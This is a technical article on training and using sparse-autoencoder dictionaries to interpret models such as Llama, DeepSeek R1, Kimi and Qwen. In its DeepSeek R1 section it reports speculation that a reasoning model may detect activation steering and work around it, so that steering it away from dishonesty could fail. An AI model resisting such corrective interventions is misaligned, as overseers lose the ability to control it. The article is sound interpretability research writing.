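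The limits have loosened since the site began running on interp-engine, which Lin (2026) released in *Introducing* for others to run on their own GPUs. The software builds on vLLM and gives access to 34 standard points inside a model. These points have the same names in every architecture, so code written for one model family needs fewer changes to work on another. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers library on DeepSeek V4 Flash. In a side-by-side demonstration on the same model, interp-engine finished about 7 times faster, and users who run one prompt at a time will probably see a speedup closer to that. Interp-engine also includes a calculator that recommends the smallest suitable GPU for a given model.

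Researchers can answer some questions without running a model. Neuronpedia has published more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and other data, and people can search more than 50 million features and other directions. In November 2026 it added 8.6 million individual neurons from nine models, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*. A researcher can look up the passages that most strongly activate a feature and judge whether its label fits. The collection may well be smaller than Goodfire's recording of one layer of Kimi, because each feature's page needs only a selection of examples. The page can't show what the feature does on text that nobody has run through the model.

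### How capture goes wrong

Mistakes in this software are common enough to plan for. While checking interp-engine on more than 50 models, Lin found several wrong outputs in other interpretability tools and helped fix them.

Matching activations to the wrong tokens is perhaps the worst mistake, because a dictionary's loss doesn't depend on the token labels, so it can train just as well on mislabelled data. The error shows up later, in the example passages. If every position is off by one, a feature for Paris will seem to respond to whatever word comes after "Paris". If the code has mixed up conversations, the passages for a feature will have nothing obvious in common. Probes are a less reliable warning, since a probe that is off by one can still score fairly well using the information a token's activation carries about its neighbours. A better test is to run a text alone, run it again in a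 busy batch, and compare the two recordings token by token. It also helps to check that the number of activations matches the number of tokens, because vLLM often computes a few tokens past the end of an answer, and *vLLM-Lens* has to discard the extra activations.

The code can also record the wrong quantity for the right token. In vLLM, a Llama layer returns two tensors, and the residual stream is their sum. A simple hook takes only the first, which is the MLP's output. That tensor has the right shape, so no error message appears, and its values look plausible. Khatri checks for this mistake by running the same small model in vLLM and in the slower Transformers library. He requires the recordings to agree to within 0.1%, whereas taking the wrong tensor gives an error of around 100%.

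A wrong chat template usually causes visible errors in the output. The model may continue the user's message, fail to stop, or skip its chain of thought. But when a researcher is recording activations on prepared text, as Goodfire did, the model generates no output that would reveal the mistake. The simplest check is to print the exact tokens, including the special markers, and Neuronpedia has a button that displays them. A sudden drop in a probe's accuracy may also indicate a wrong template, since Khatri warns that probes can get worse when the template changes.

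Quantization, or storing the weights in fewer bits, degrades a model more gradually. Rounding to a common 8-bit format can change a weight by up to about 6%, against 0.4% for the usual 16-bit format. The model's output may read just as well, but a dictionary trained on the 16-bit model will reconstruct the activations a little less accurately, and features near the cut-off will switch on or off. Running the same passages through both versions shows how large the shift is. DeepSeek released R1 with 8-bit weights, so for that model the concern applies to 4-bit copies. If the original is too big to run, comparing both versions of a smaller model from the same family gives a rough estimate of the error.

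## Training dictionaries on an 8-billion-parameter model

Once researchers can record activations, they can train a dictionary on them or download an existing one. In October 2024, a team mostly from Fudan University (He et al.) released Llama Scope, a set of 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. Later releases for open-weight models follow much of its design, and the paper describes the training step by step.

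Earlier that year, Templeton and colleagues had trained dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI had trained them on one late layer of GPT-4. Google's Gemma Scope covered every layer of two open models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, but Google kept the training text private. Llama Scope, by He and colleagues, also covered every layer, and it used public text, so other groups can repeat the training.

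### What the 256 dictionaries cover

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and He and colleagues trained dictionaries at four positions in each.

| Position | Input | What the dictionary tries to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | The stream after the layer | The same vector |
| Attention output | What the attention block adds | The same vector |
| MLP output | What the MLP adds | The same vector |
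| Transcoder | The rescaled stream entering the MLP | What the MLP adds |

Suppose a feature for French is active in the residual stream after layer 15. Any earlier layer could have put it there. If the dictionary for layer 15's MLP output also has an active French feature, the MLP probably contributed. The transcoder connects the MLP's input to its output, so it also helps to show what the MLP was responding to.

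Each of the 32 layers has 4 positions, and each position has two dictionaries, for a total of 256. The narrow dictionary has 8 times as many features as the activation has numbers, and the wide one has 32 times as many. The encoder and the decoder each need one weight for every pairing of a feature with one of the activation's 4,096 numbers. Leaving out the biases, which are tiny, this gives the following sizes.

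| | Narrow (8x) | Wide (32x) |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Weights in one dictionary | 268 million | 1.07 billion |
| Dictionaries in the suite | 128 | 128 |
| Weights in total | 34 billion | 137 billion |

The suite therefore has about 21 million features and about 172 billion weights, roughly 21 times as many weights as the model itself. Many of the features must be near-copies of one another, since a concept that stays in the residual stream can appear in the dictionary for every layer it passes through.

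A narrow transcoder is one and a half times as big as the Llama MLP block it imitates, which has about 176 million weights. The transcoder is easier to interpret because only about 50 of its features are active on a given token. Few people need the whole suite at once, and one narrow dictionary takes up only about 0.5 GB at 16 bits.

### The training recipe

Meta hasn't released Llama's training data, so He and colleagues used SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, code, books and papers. They kept the proportions of its sources, which prevents a dictionary from specialising in, say, code. But SlimPajama is mostly English, so the dictionaries may be missing concepts that Llama learned mainly from other languages.

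They cut each document to 1,024 tokens, which stops a few long books from supplying a large share of the activations. They also left out activations from the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, note that special tokens often have very large activations. Because training minimises squared error, a few such activations could distort it.

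A token takes up 2 bytes as text, but its activation at one position in the model takes up 8,192. The training script in *Language Model SAEs*, the code library from Fudan's OpenMOSS group, uses 800 million tokens for a narrow dictionary and 1.6 billion for a wide one. Saving the activations of 800 million tokens at one position would take about 6.6 TB.

He and colleagues avoided this by computing activations during training. Llama fills a buffer in memory with activations, the software shuffles them, and the dictionary trains on random draws until half of them are used. Llama then refills the buffer, and the software shuffles it again. Shuffling matters because activations from the same document tend to be similar. The script trains on 2,048 activations at a time, and without shuffling these could all come from two documents. Its buffer holds 500,000 activations, enough for nearly 500 full-length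 documents.

With this method, Llama has to process the text again for each new dictionary, even at the same position. But a university group can use it to train a dictionary on a single A100, an older data-centre GPU, without a large, fast disk system.

**Normalisation.** Activations are much longer vectors at some positions than at others, so training settings that work at one position could fail at another. He and colleagues multiply all the activations at a position by a constant:

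$$S = \frac{\sqrt{4096}}{\text{average length of the activations}}$$

Multiplying each dictionary's input activations by a constant brings their average length to 64, and the same learning rate then works for all 256 dictionaries. After training, the constant is folded into the dictionary's weights so that users can feed in ordinary activations.

**Weighted TopK.** TopK keeps the features with the highest scores, but a high score doesn't always mean a large contribution. A feature adds its strength times its decoder column to the reconstruction. With a strength of 2 and a column of length 0.5, it adds a vector of length 1. Another feature with a strength of only 1.5 and a column of length 1 adds more, yet plain TopK would rank it lower. He and colleagues therefore rank features by

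$$s_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the feature's encoder weights and bias and $d_i$ is its decoder column.

The earlier solution was to reset every column to length one after each training step, but He and colleagues suspect that a correction commonly used with these resets adds noise to training. In their comparison, the version with resets explained at least 5 percentage points less of the variance. They also suspect a bug in their implementation of the reset method, so the comparison is only weak evidence that training without resets works better.

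Under TopK, a feature that never makes the top 50 has no effect on the reconstruction, so training can't improve it and it can stay unused for a long time. He and colleagues address this with K annealing. They start with 4,096 active features per token and gradually reduce the number to 50 over the first 10% of training, which gives nearly every feature a chance to learn something. In a test without this schedule, the features started to fire only about a third of the way through training. Both versions ended with the same error, so annealing seems to speed up training without improving the final fit.

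**Conversion to a fixed threshold.** TopK allows exactly 50 features on every token, whether the token is a comma or a technical term in a dense sentence. A relevant feature can be switched off simply because 50 others are stronger. After training, He and colleagues rescale the decoder columns to length one, so that a feature's strength $z_i$ equals the size of its contribution, and replace TopK with a threshold $\theta$:

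$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This function, called JumpReLU, has a threshold set so that 50 features are active on average. One token might now have 35 active features and another 70, and whether a feature is active no longer depends on the strength of the others. He et al. tried the conversion on the 32 narrow residual-stream dictionaries and found almost no change in error or L0. Dictionaries can be trained with a threshold from the start, but TopK lets the researcher choose the L0 in advance.

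### How good the dictionaries are

He et al. compared their method with the older kind of dictionary, which has no fixed limit on active features. They measured how much of the activation each dictionary recovered and how much worse Llama predicted the next token when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. On the residual stream at three layers, their method reduced the average number of active features per token (L0) from about 150 to 50, leaving fewer for a person to read, with equal or better results on both measures.

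However, the individual features weren't any clearer. He and colleagues drew 768 features at random from narrow dictionaries of both kinds. GPT-4o read the 20 passages on which each feature was most active and rated their consistency from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions). The two kinds of dictionary scored about the same. He and colleagues also checked some features by hand and found that about 10% were uninterpretable.

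That 10% is probably optimistic. It includes only features with a score of 1 and leaves out those with a score of 2, which means a broad theme without much structure. The test also used only the strongest activations, so a feature that responds most strongly to passages about tax law and weakly to many unrelated topics would still get a high score.

Wide dictionaries had lower error than narrow ones at the same L0. This could have been just because they added entries for common combinations of features that the narrow dictionaries already had, so He and colleagues looked at an example. The wide dictionary at layer 15 has a feature that fires only on Brexit, and its closest counterpart in the smaller dictionaries is a general feature for historical movements. This suggests that wider dictionaries can add new concepts, but it is only one example, picked from a cluster of features about wars,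 pandemics and other disasters.

The extra width was of little use for attention outputs. In the notes that accompany the files, He and colleagues advise against using the 32 wide attention dictionaries, which make up about a fifth of the suite's weights, because many of their features never fire. The researchers didn't know why at the time. In August 2025, OpenMOSS reported that attention outputs mostly occupy a small part of the available space, so features that start out pointing elsewhere have little to respond to. The group proposed initializing new features inside that part.

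### Longer texts and the instruct model

A dictionary is more useful if it also works on text and models that it wasn't trained on. He and colleagues first tested the suite on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times the training length. In the last 1,024 tokens, the average error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. (L0 could rise only because of the fixed threshold, since TopK would have kept it at exactly 50.)

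This is a fairly small loss. He et al. also report that the error levels off at around 8,192 tokens, but they tested no longer contexts. Llama 3.1 accepts up to about 128,000 tokens, so researchers studying long documents would need to measure the error again.

In the second test, He and colleagues applied the residual-stream dictionaries they had trained on the base model to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They ran the instruct model on about 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT. The dictionaries for the final layer did noticeably worse, but those for the other layers showed no significant decline.

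Using the wide dictionary's reconstruction at layer 15 raised next-token prediction loss by 0.162 on the base model and 0.090 on the instruct model. These increases mean that the probability the model gives to the correct next token fell by about 15% and 9% respectively, on a geometric average. The dictionary was trained on the base model but seems to suit the instruct model better, although this result looks better than it is.

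He and colleagues are right not to draw this conclusion, because the base model was predicting SlimPajama text while the instruct model was predicting chats. Their explanation is that the chat task is more robust to errors in the activations. After "I hope this", for example, an assistant's next word is very likely to be "helps", and a slightly damaged activation probably won't change that. Running both models on the same conversations would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model.

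Averages can also hide specific gaps in a dictionary. If instruction training created a new direction for refusing requests, a dictionary trained on the base model might have no feature for it, yet the average loss would barely rise because few tokens in ordinary chats involve a refusal. The result is a good reason to try the base dictionaries on an instruct model, but failing to find a feature there is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

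### Why the explained variance is too high

He and colleagues measure reconstruction by explained variance, which they define as

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

The usual definition divides by the squared distance between $x$ and the average activation. Here the denominator is the squared length of $x$, which includes the part shared by all activations. Reproducing this shared part improves a dictionary's score, even though it carries no information about any particular token.

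Suppose the activations have an average squared length of 100, of which 50 comes from the shared mean, and the dictionary's squared error is 20. Without subtracting the mean, the formula gives 1 − 20/100, or 80%. With the mean subtracted, it gives 1 − 20/50, or 60%. A useless dictionary that always produced the mean would score 50% in the first calculation and 0% in the second.

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, made the same omission in an experiment on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and then corrected it. The experiment replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster, and leaving out the mean at each position had raised the explained variance by about 3 to 8 percentage points. On one layer, the correction lowered it from 80% to 72%. The effect on Llama could be larger or smaller, depending on the size of its mean at each position.

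The new dictionaries can still be compared with the older kind, because both use the same activations and so the same denominator. Comparing layers is riskier, since the mean may be larger in one than in another. Comparing the figures with those in other papers is riskier still. Heimersheim found that two common tools, SAELens and SAEBench, average the ratio over tokens, while the usual formula divides the total error by the total variance. In that experiment, mixing up the two definitions caused a bigger problem than the mean did. The increase in prediction loss doesn't depend on any of these choices, so it is safer to compare, at least on the same text.

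### Later dictionaries for 8-billion-parameter Llama models

In January 2025, Goodfire released a dictionary trained on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It covers only layer 19 and has an L0 of 91, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The training text was LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. A dictionary trained on chats is more likely to have features for apologies, refusals and other assistant behaviors, and less likely to cover topics that rarely come up in them.

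Goodfire built its dictionary partly for steering, and tested it by steering the model towards behaviours like melancholy or talking like a pirate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the answers from 0 to 10 for coherence and relevance. McGrath and colleagues found that narrower and sparser dictionaries than usual work better for steering, whereas wider ones are probably better for classifying text. There may be no single best dictionary for a layer, so researchers have reason to check what a dictionary was built for before using it.

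Goodfire removed about 30% of the dictionary's features before releasing it, some because they never fired and others because they were harmful. McGrath and colleagues don't say how many features fell into each group. Most of the harmful ones related to graphic descriptions of crimes, which appear in the chat data. Someone studying how Llama handles violent requests could mistake a deleted feature for a concept the model lacks. Safety researchers can ask Goodfire for the full version.

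Goodfire released its dictionary under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, while He and colleagues released theirs under Apache 2.0. Goodfire's choice is the more cautious one, given how broadly Meta words its terms. Neuronpedia hosts a more recent alternative for layer 19 of the instruct model, a dictionary by Andy Arditi with 131,072 features.

In February 2025, OpenMOSS used its own method to train Llama Scope R1, a set of dictionaries for the distilled reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* contains three versions, each apparently trained on 800 million tokens. One uses only SlimPajama, another uses only OpenR1-Math-220k, a collection of maths problems with written-out reasoning, and the third uses equal amounts of both. The files take up 103 GB, almost exactly what 96 narrow dictionaries would need at 32-bit precision, which suggests that each version has one dictionary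 per layer.

Researchers can compare the three versions to test how the training text affects which features a dictionary finds. If a feature for noticing a mistake appears only in the dictionaries trained on maths, ordinary web text isn't enough to find it, and a general-purpose dictionary may miss much of what is distinctive about a reasoning model. Researchers have to run that comparison themselves because the model card OpenMOSS published contains only the licence.

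The card doesn't give the length of the training texts. Length matters more here than it did for the base model because chains of thought often run to several thousand tokens, and the original Llama Scope used only the first 1,024 tokens of each document. If OpenMOSS cut the maths texts in the same way, the dictionaries were trained mostly on the problem and the opening steps, and much less on the later checking and the final answer. Researchers studying those later stages should measure the reconstruction error there before relying on the features.

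OpenMOSS has since extended the series to Qwen. The documentation for its current library, *Llamascopium*, includes an example that loads a "Llama Scope 2" transcoder for Qwen3-1.7B. The transcoder's name indicates that it is 8 times as wide as the residual stream, like the narrow dictionaries of 2024, but keeps 128 features active instead of 50.

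## Training dictionaries on models of 70 billion parameters and more

Llama Scope covers every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. The best-known dictionaries for models of 70 billion parameters and more come from Goodfire, and each covers only one layer.

Training a dictionary for every layer of a 70-billion-parameter model takes a lot of compute. As a rule of thumb, a model does two arithmetic operations per weight for every token it reads, or about 140 billion for Llama 3.3 70B. Training takes about six operations per weight. Llama's residual stream has 8,192 numbers, so a dictionary with 8 times as many features has 1.07 billion weights and takes about 6.4 billion operations per token to train. That adds about 5% to the compute needed to run Llama. Training one for each of its 80 layers would take nearly four times as much compute as running the model, and dictionaries for attention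 and MLP outputs would add to that.

With a dictionary for only one layer, a researcher can't compare layers to find out where in the model a feature arose, as they can with Llama Scope. The choice of layer also matters more. Goodfire has consistently chosen one about 60% of the way through the model: layer 19 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 50 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B and layer 37 of 61 in DeepSeek R1.

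The training text also differs. Llama Scope used web pages, books and code, whereas Goodfire used conversations for Llama and written-out reasoning for R1. Goodfire says larger models also need more text because they represent more concepts and finer distinctions. It estimates that tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a smaller model, while Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions. Tens of millions looks like a bare minimum, since Llama Scope used 800 million tokens for a narrow dictionary on an 8-billion-parameter model.

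The table compares the dictionaries. A dash marks a figure that Goodfire's announcements and model cards leave out.

| Model | Layer | Features | Active per token | Training text | What Goodfire published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 50 | 65,536 | 121 | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Weights, with some features removed |
| DeepSeek R1, general | 37 | – | – | Goodfire's own reasoning dataset | Weights, training text, top examples |
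| DeepSeek R1, maths | 37 | 28,672 | 128 | OpenR1-Math | Weights, top examples |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | – | – | – | 3 billion tokens | A description and demonstrations |

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the width of the Llama dictionary as 65,536 features, which is consistent with the size of the download. Two matrices of 65,536 by 8,192 numbers, at four bytes per number, take up 4.29 GB, and the file in Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* is 4.3 GB. The settings file in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* lists an input of 7,168 numbers for the maths dictionary and four times that many features.

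The maths dictionary's settings specify its L0 of 128 directly, but the Llama dictionary seems to be the older kind with no fixed limit, so its L0 of 121 is only an average. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes a dictionary of that kind for a smaller Llama, and McGrath and colleagues followed broadly the same method for the 70-billion-parameter model.

### Llama 3.3 70B

McGrath and colleagues were surprised by how varied the features were, given that the training text was all chat. They found clusters for cognitive biases, biomedical knowledge, physics, programming and the sounds of words. Chat data has a lot of boilerplate, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, which appears in every conversation. On their map of the dictionary, many features for boilerplate and special tokens sit far from the other features. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the dictionary and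 Llama may both have memorised text that repeats so often.

Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the features (roughly 2,300) before release, compared with 30% for its dictionary for the 8-billion-parameter model. Again, this 3.5% includes both harmful features and features that never fired. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features, leaving about 4,000 without labels. They suggest that the removals may explain the gap, but 2,300 removals would account for a little over half of it.

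McGrath and colleagues steered Llama by turning up a feature for talking like a pirate while asking it about the Andromeda Galaxy. Claude rated each answer from 0 to 100 on how coherent and pirate-like it was.

| Strength | Style | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech | – |
| About 0.5 | Full pirate speech, and a sharp rise in Claude's rating | Accuracy starts to slip after this |
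| 0.6 | Full pirate speech | Mostly right, apart from the galaxy's size |
| 1.0 | Full pirate speech | Many wrong, with nautical units like knots and everyday magnitudes |
| 1.4 | Full pirate speech, still highly rated | All wrong |

An automatic search for the best strength could easily return 1.4, because nobody had asked Claude to check the facts. McGrath and colleagues say that a separate rating for accuracy would presumably solve this problem, but they expect other problems and still want people to read the answers.

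They don't know how steering causes factual errors. Some of the errors may come from playing a pirate, since a pirate might measure a galaxy in knots. Researchers could test this by asking an unsteered Llama to talk like a pirate and counting its mistakes. If it made far fewer, steering would be the likely cause. The example also covers only one feature and one question, so other features may cause errors at quite different steering strengths.

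**Narrow and wide dictionaries.** McGrath and colleagues prefer narrow dictionaries for steering and wide ones for classification. They also suggest using layers in the middle of the model for steering and layers at the start or end, depending on the task, for classification. They give no figures for either preference.

Width may matter because wide dictionaries split concepts up. A narrow dictionary might have a single feature for pirate speech, while a wide one might have separate features for pirate greetings, nautical vocabulary and dropped consonants. Turning up one of these would produce only part of the style. But someone sorting text might want that precision, for example to find only the greetings.

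McGrath and colleagues suggest two designs that might serve both purposes: crosscoders, which are dictionaries that cover several layers at once, and Matryoshka dictionaries, which learn nested sets of features, from broad to fine.

### How other researchers have used the Llama dictionary

Jiang and colleagues use the dictionary to analyse text, including text generated by other models. They run each document through Llama and record each feature's highest activation in the document. This produces a list of 65,536 numbers, one per feature. Most of the numbers are zero, and nearly all the features have a label. To compare two collections, they look for features that are active in a much larger share of the documents in one than in the other.

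Researchers used a dictionary to compare Grok-4 with nine other models on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 was 20 percentage points more likely to clarify ambiguities and 46 points more likely to invite further interaction. Using the dictionary cost between a half and an eighth as much as asking a language model to compare the answers, and the differences it found were larger on average. The researchers also searched the fine-tuning data of Tülu 3, a model from Ai2, and found that the model had learned to write "I hope it is correct" from maths prompts in a particular format.

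In another test, the researchers hid ten artificial texts, including Croatian ones full of emojis, among 990 ordinary documents to see whether the method would find the planted patterns. The dictionary method picked out the odd combinations. A language model that read the same documents found them only when the documents were in certain orders.

This is probably the safest use of the dictionary, because it needs correct labels but doesn't depend on whether Llama uses the features to produce its answers. The labels still need checking, and Jiang and colleagues rewrote the labels of the top 200 features before comparing models. Their results suggest that a dictionary only 8 times as wide as the stream can classify text well, although a wider one might do better.

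**Deception features and claims of consciousness.** Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told Llama to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious. In each trial they also steered two to four features with labels about deception or role-play. Llama claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials when they turned the features down, and in 16% when they turned them up.

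Berg and colleagues argue that if Llama's claims to have experiences were role-play, amplifying its role-play features should have produced more of them. They suggest that Llama may instead be playing a role when it denies having experiences. They don't conclude that Llama is conscious, and they acknowledge that it could be imitating human descriptions of inner life without representing this internally as role-play.

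Another possibility is that the steering weakens a trained habit of denying consciousness. Berg and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against this. The same steering had little effect on prompts for violent or sexual content, which training also discourages, and it produced no claims of experience when Llama hadn't first been told to focus on itself. These results make a general loosening of training less likely, but they are also consistent with a narrower effect on denials of consciousness. Berg and colleagues say that settling this would require base models, and Meta has never released one for Llama 3.3.

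They also tested the features on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama's truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up, which they take as a sign that the features relate to honesty in general. But turning up the pirate feature, which had nothing to do with deception, also ruined Llama's factual accuracy, so some of the gap may come from damage that steering does to any answer.

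**Recovery from steering.** *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama sometimes gets back on topic while the steering is still on. In one example, the researchers asked Llama how to calculate probability while turning up a feature for body positions. Llama began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then explained probability fairly well, with a stray reference to Snell's law of optics.

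Recoveries like this are rare. Claude 4.5 Haiku checked 4,877 steered answers for explicit restarts and scored the attempts before and after each one. Llama restarted in 7.4% of the steered answers, and it both restarted and improved in 3.8% of them. It did not restart in any of the 7,892 unsteered answers. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, recovered in fewer than 1% of answers. McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether size, architecture or training explains the difference.

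Llama doesn't need to sense interference with its activations to restart an answer, because reading off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama off-topic text from steered answers, as if it had written the text itself. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. In the matched steered runs, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about 50% of its corrections succeeded. Steering therefore makes both restarting and correcting the answer harder.

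How Llama stays on topic afterwards is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues scored steered text for relevance in 447 cases:

| What came before the scored text | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| On-topic text from an unsteered Llama | 30.4 |
| Llama's own off-topic start and correction | 54.5 |

Recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, since "that's not right" is a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text, or some internal process might contribute.

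McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in the restarts by comparing answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Zeroing the 26 features they found lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random features with similar activity didn't reduce recoveries. The 26 features seem to play a part, but Llama still restarted about three-quarters as often without them. They don't claim to have found a clean monitoring circuit, partly because the features' labels are so mixed.

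They took directions from the layer 50 dictionary but added them at layer 33, about 41% of the way through the model, because the results were better there. This is relevant to Goodfire's advice about steering near the middle of a model. Using a different layer can work because both layers share one residual stream, though a direction may not represent quite the same thing 17 layers earlier. Directions made from Wikipedia text also produced recoveries, in 3.6% of answers, so the recoveries don't depend on the dictionary.

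*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for reasoning features in six models, using Goodfire's dictionaries for the two Llama models. The search used 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and steering was applied at the layer where the features were found. One feature and one steering strength per model were fixed on separate validation questions before the final tests, a sensible precaution given how much the pirate results changed with strength.

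Anyone repeating these studies will need different software, because Goodfire retired its demonstration site and API in February 2026. McKenzie and colleagues had used the API to find their 26 features. The dictionary is still available, and Neuronpedia added labels, activations and steering for it in November 2025, according to its *Fall Update*. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* page lists no other dictionary for the model.

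### DeepSeek R1

Goodfire trained two dictionaries on the full R1, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. For researchers who can't run the model, it also published databases of the passages on which each feature is most active. Someone with an ordinary computer can look up a feature for backtracking and judge whether its passages show backtracking, but can't test the feature on new text or use it to steer the model. The first upload of the general dictionary was wrong and was replaced with the correct version on 17 April, according to Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, so copies downloaded before then need replacing.

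Goodfire reported two surprises from steering R1, which it said it hadn't seen in models without reasoning training.

Goodfire usually steers a model from the first token of its response, but this failed with R1. Steering took effect only after R1 had written something like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". In Goodfire's example, the researchers ask "What is 1024 times 2?" and turn up a feature for division to make R1 divide instead of multiply.

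More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought start with "Okay,". Goodfire hypothesizes that R1 treats the opening phrase as part of the prompt because its training examples so often began that way. Attention sinks, tokens where activations are far stronger than usual, normally come at the very start of a response. In R1, Goodfire found them towards the end of the opening phrase, as if the response proper began there.

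The evidence fits the hypothesis but doesn't rule out simpler ones. For instance, a moderate push may not change the next few words if they are almost certain. That would explain why the opening resists steering, but not why steering should fail later if the researchers left it on. In that case, the early push might have disrupted the attention sinks. Comparing a push only during the opening, only after it, and throughout would help separate these explanations.

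Researchers should check where a reasoning model's response really starts before deciding that a feature has no effect. Goodfire found that the active features changed sharply between the prompt (together with the response's opening phrase), the chain of thought and the final answer. A dictionary trained mostly on prompts could therefore work poorly on the chain of thought and the final answer.

Steering a feature too strongly usually makes a model produce nonsense. With some features of DeepSeek R1, too much steering first brought back the model's normal behaviour, and nonsense appeared only at still higher strengths. Goodfire's example is a feature for answering quickly, which shortens R1's reasoning about the meaning of life.

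Goodfire suspects that R1 implicitly recognises when its activations are badly disturbed, then stops and corrects course. Reasoning models often abandon a failing approach and try another, so their training might have encouraged some awareness of confusion. If so, a reasoning model might be difficult to steer away from dishonesty, because it could work around the change.

R1 may instead go back to normal without recognising anything. Later layers learned to respond to features at ordinary strengths, so a feature far outside that range might stop having its usual effect. The dictionary includes features for backtracking, which can be used to test this. If R1 is correcting itself, those features should become more active when the original behaviour returns.

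The recoveries in Llama 3.3 70B make it less likely that recovering from steering is unique to reasoning models, but they may not be the same phenomenon as R1's. Llama's recoveries were most common slightly below McKenzie and colleagues' standard steering strength, and became rarer as the strength increased. R1's normal behaviour returned only when Goodfire steered it more strongly than necessary. Llama's corrections were also explicit in the text, so a similar test on R1 could begin by checking for phrases like "wait" at the strengths where its normal behaviour returns.

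Goodfire said it hadn't systematically investigated how often either effect occurs or what causes it, and it reported the return to normal for "some features" without saying how many it had tried. Both effects are worth checking for in other reasoning models, but so far they are one company's observations of R1.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and newer models

Goodfire trained a dictionary on Kimi K2 Thinking using its 3 billion recorded activations. It showed some of the features and gave examples of steering the chain of thought. Goodfire staff also discussed steering a trillion-parameter model in real time on the podcast Latent Space.

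One clear advantage of steering over prompting is timing, since a researcher can wait until Kimi has chosen an approach, turn up a feature for doubt, and see whether it reconsiders. Goodfire instead stresses that it could steer a coding model's reasoning, and says that prompts generally change only the output. That claim about prompts seems too strong, since a prompt can easily change what a model reasons about.

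These demonstrations show that dictionary training and steering can work at this scale, but Goodfire reported no reconstruction error, L0 or steering success rate, so it's unclear how well they work. It also didn't say whether Kimi shares R1's two quirks, which would have been a useful comparison because both are reasoning models with similar architectures.

Goodfire doesn't seem to have released the dictionary. Its announcement doesn't mention a download, and in June 2026 Goodfire's Hugging Face page listed six public models, none of them for Kimi. Outsiders therefore can't check the features, though they could train their own dictionary, since Kimi's weights are public.

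Researchers working on newer models should check which version a dictionary was trained on. Goodfire and Andy Arditi have both published dictionaries for the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss. Its residual stream has 2,880 numbers, the same as gpt-oss-120b's, so the software would accept activations from the larger model without an error. The features would almost certainly be meaningless, because nothing makes two separately trained models use the same direction for the same concept. Likewise, a dictionary for an earlier GLM, DeepSeek or Kimi model is no substitute for one trained on GLM-5, DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3 itself.

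For some questions, a smaller model that has its own dictionary may be better. Neuronpedia lists a dictionary by Bartosz Cywinski for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. A researcher who finds an interesting feature can investigate it further using Olmo's public training data.

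## What a developer can do with dictionaries for its own models

Goodfire and OpenMOSS trained their dictionaries on other companies' models. Alibaba's Qwen team knows what went into its own models and can change how it trains the next ones. In May 2026 it published *Qwen-Scope*, a set of dictionaries for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, along with experiments that use the dictionaries to steer models, compare benchmarks, sort and write data, and improve training.

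| Model | Type | Layers | Stream width | Features (number active per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Dense, base | 28 | 2,048 | 32,768 (50 or 100) |
| Qwen3-8B | Dense, base | 36 | 4,096 | 65,536 (50 or 100) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE, base | 48 | 2,048 | 32,768 (50) or 131,072 (100) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Dense, base | 24 | 2,048 | 32,768 (50 or 100) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dense, base | 32 | 4,096 | 65,536 (50 or 100) |
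| Qwen3.5-27B | Dense, instruct | 64 | 5,120 | 81,920 (50 or 100) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MoE, base | 40 | 2,048 | 32,768 (50) or 131,072 (100) |

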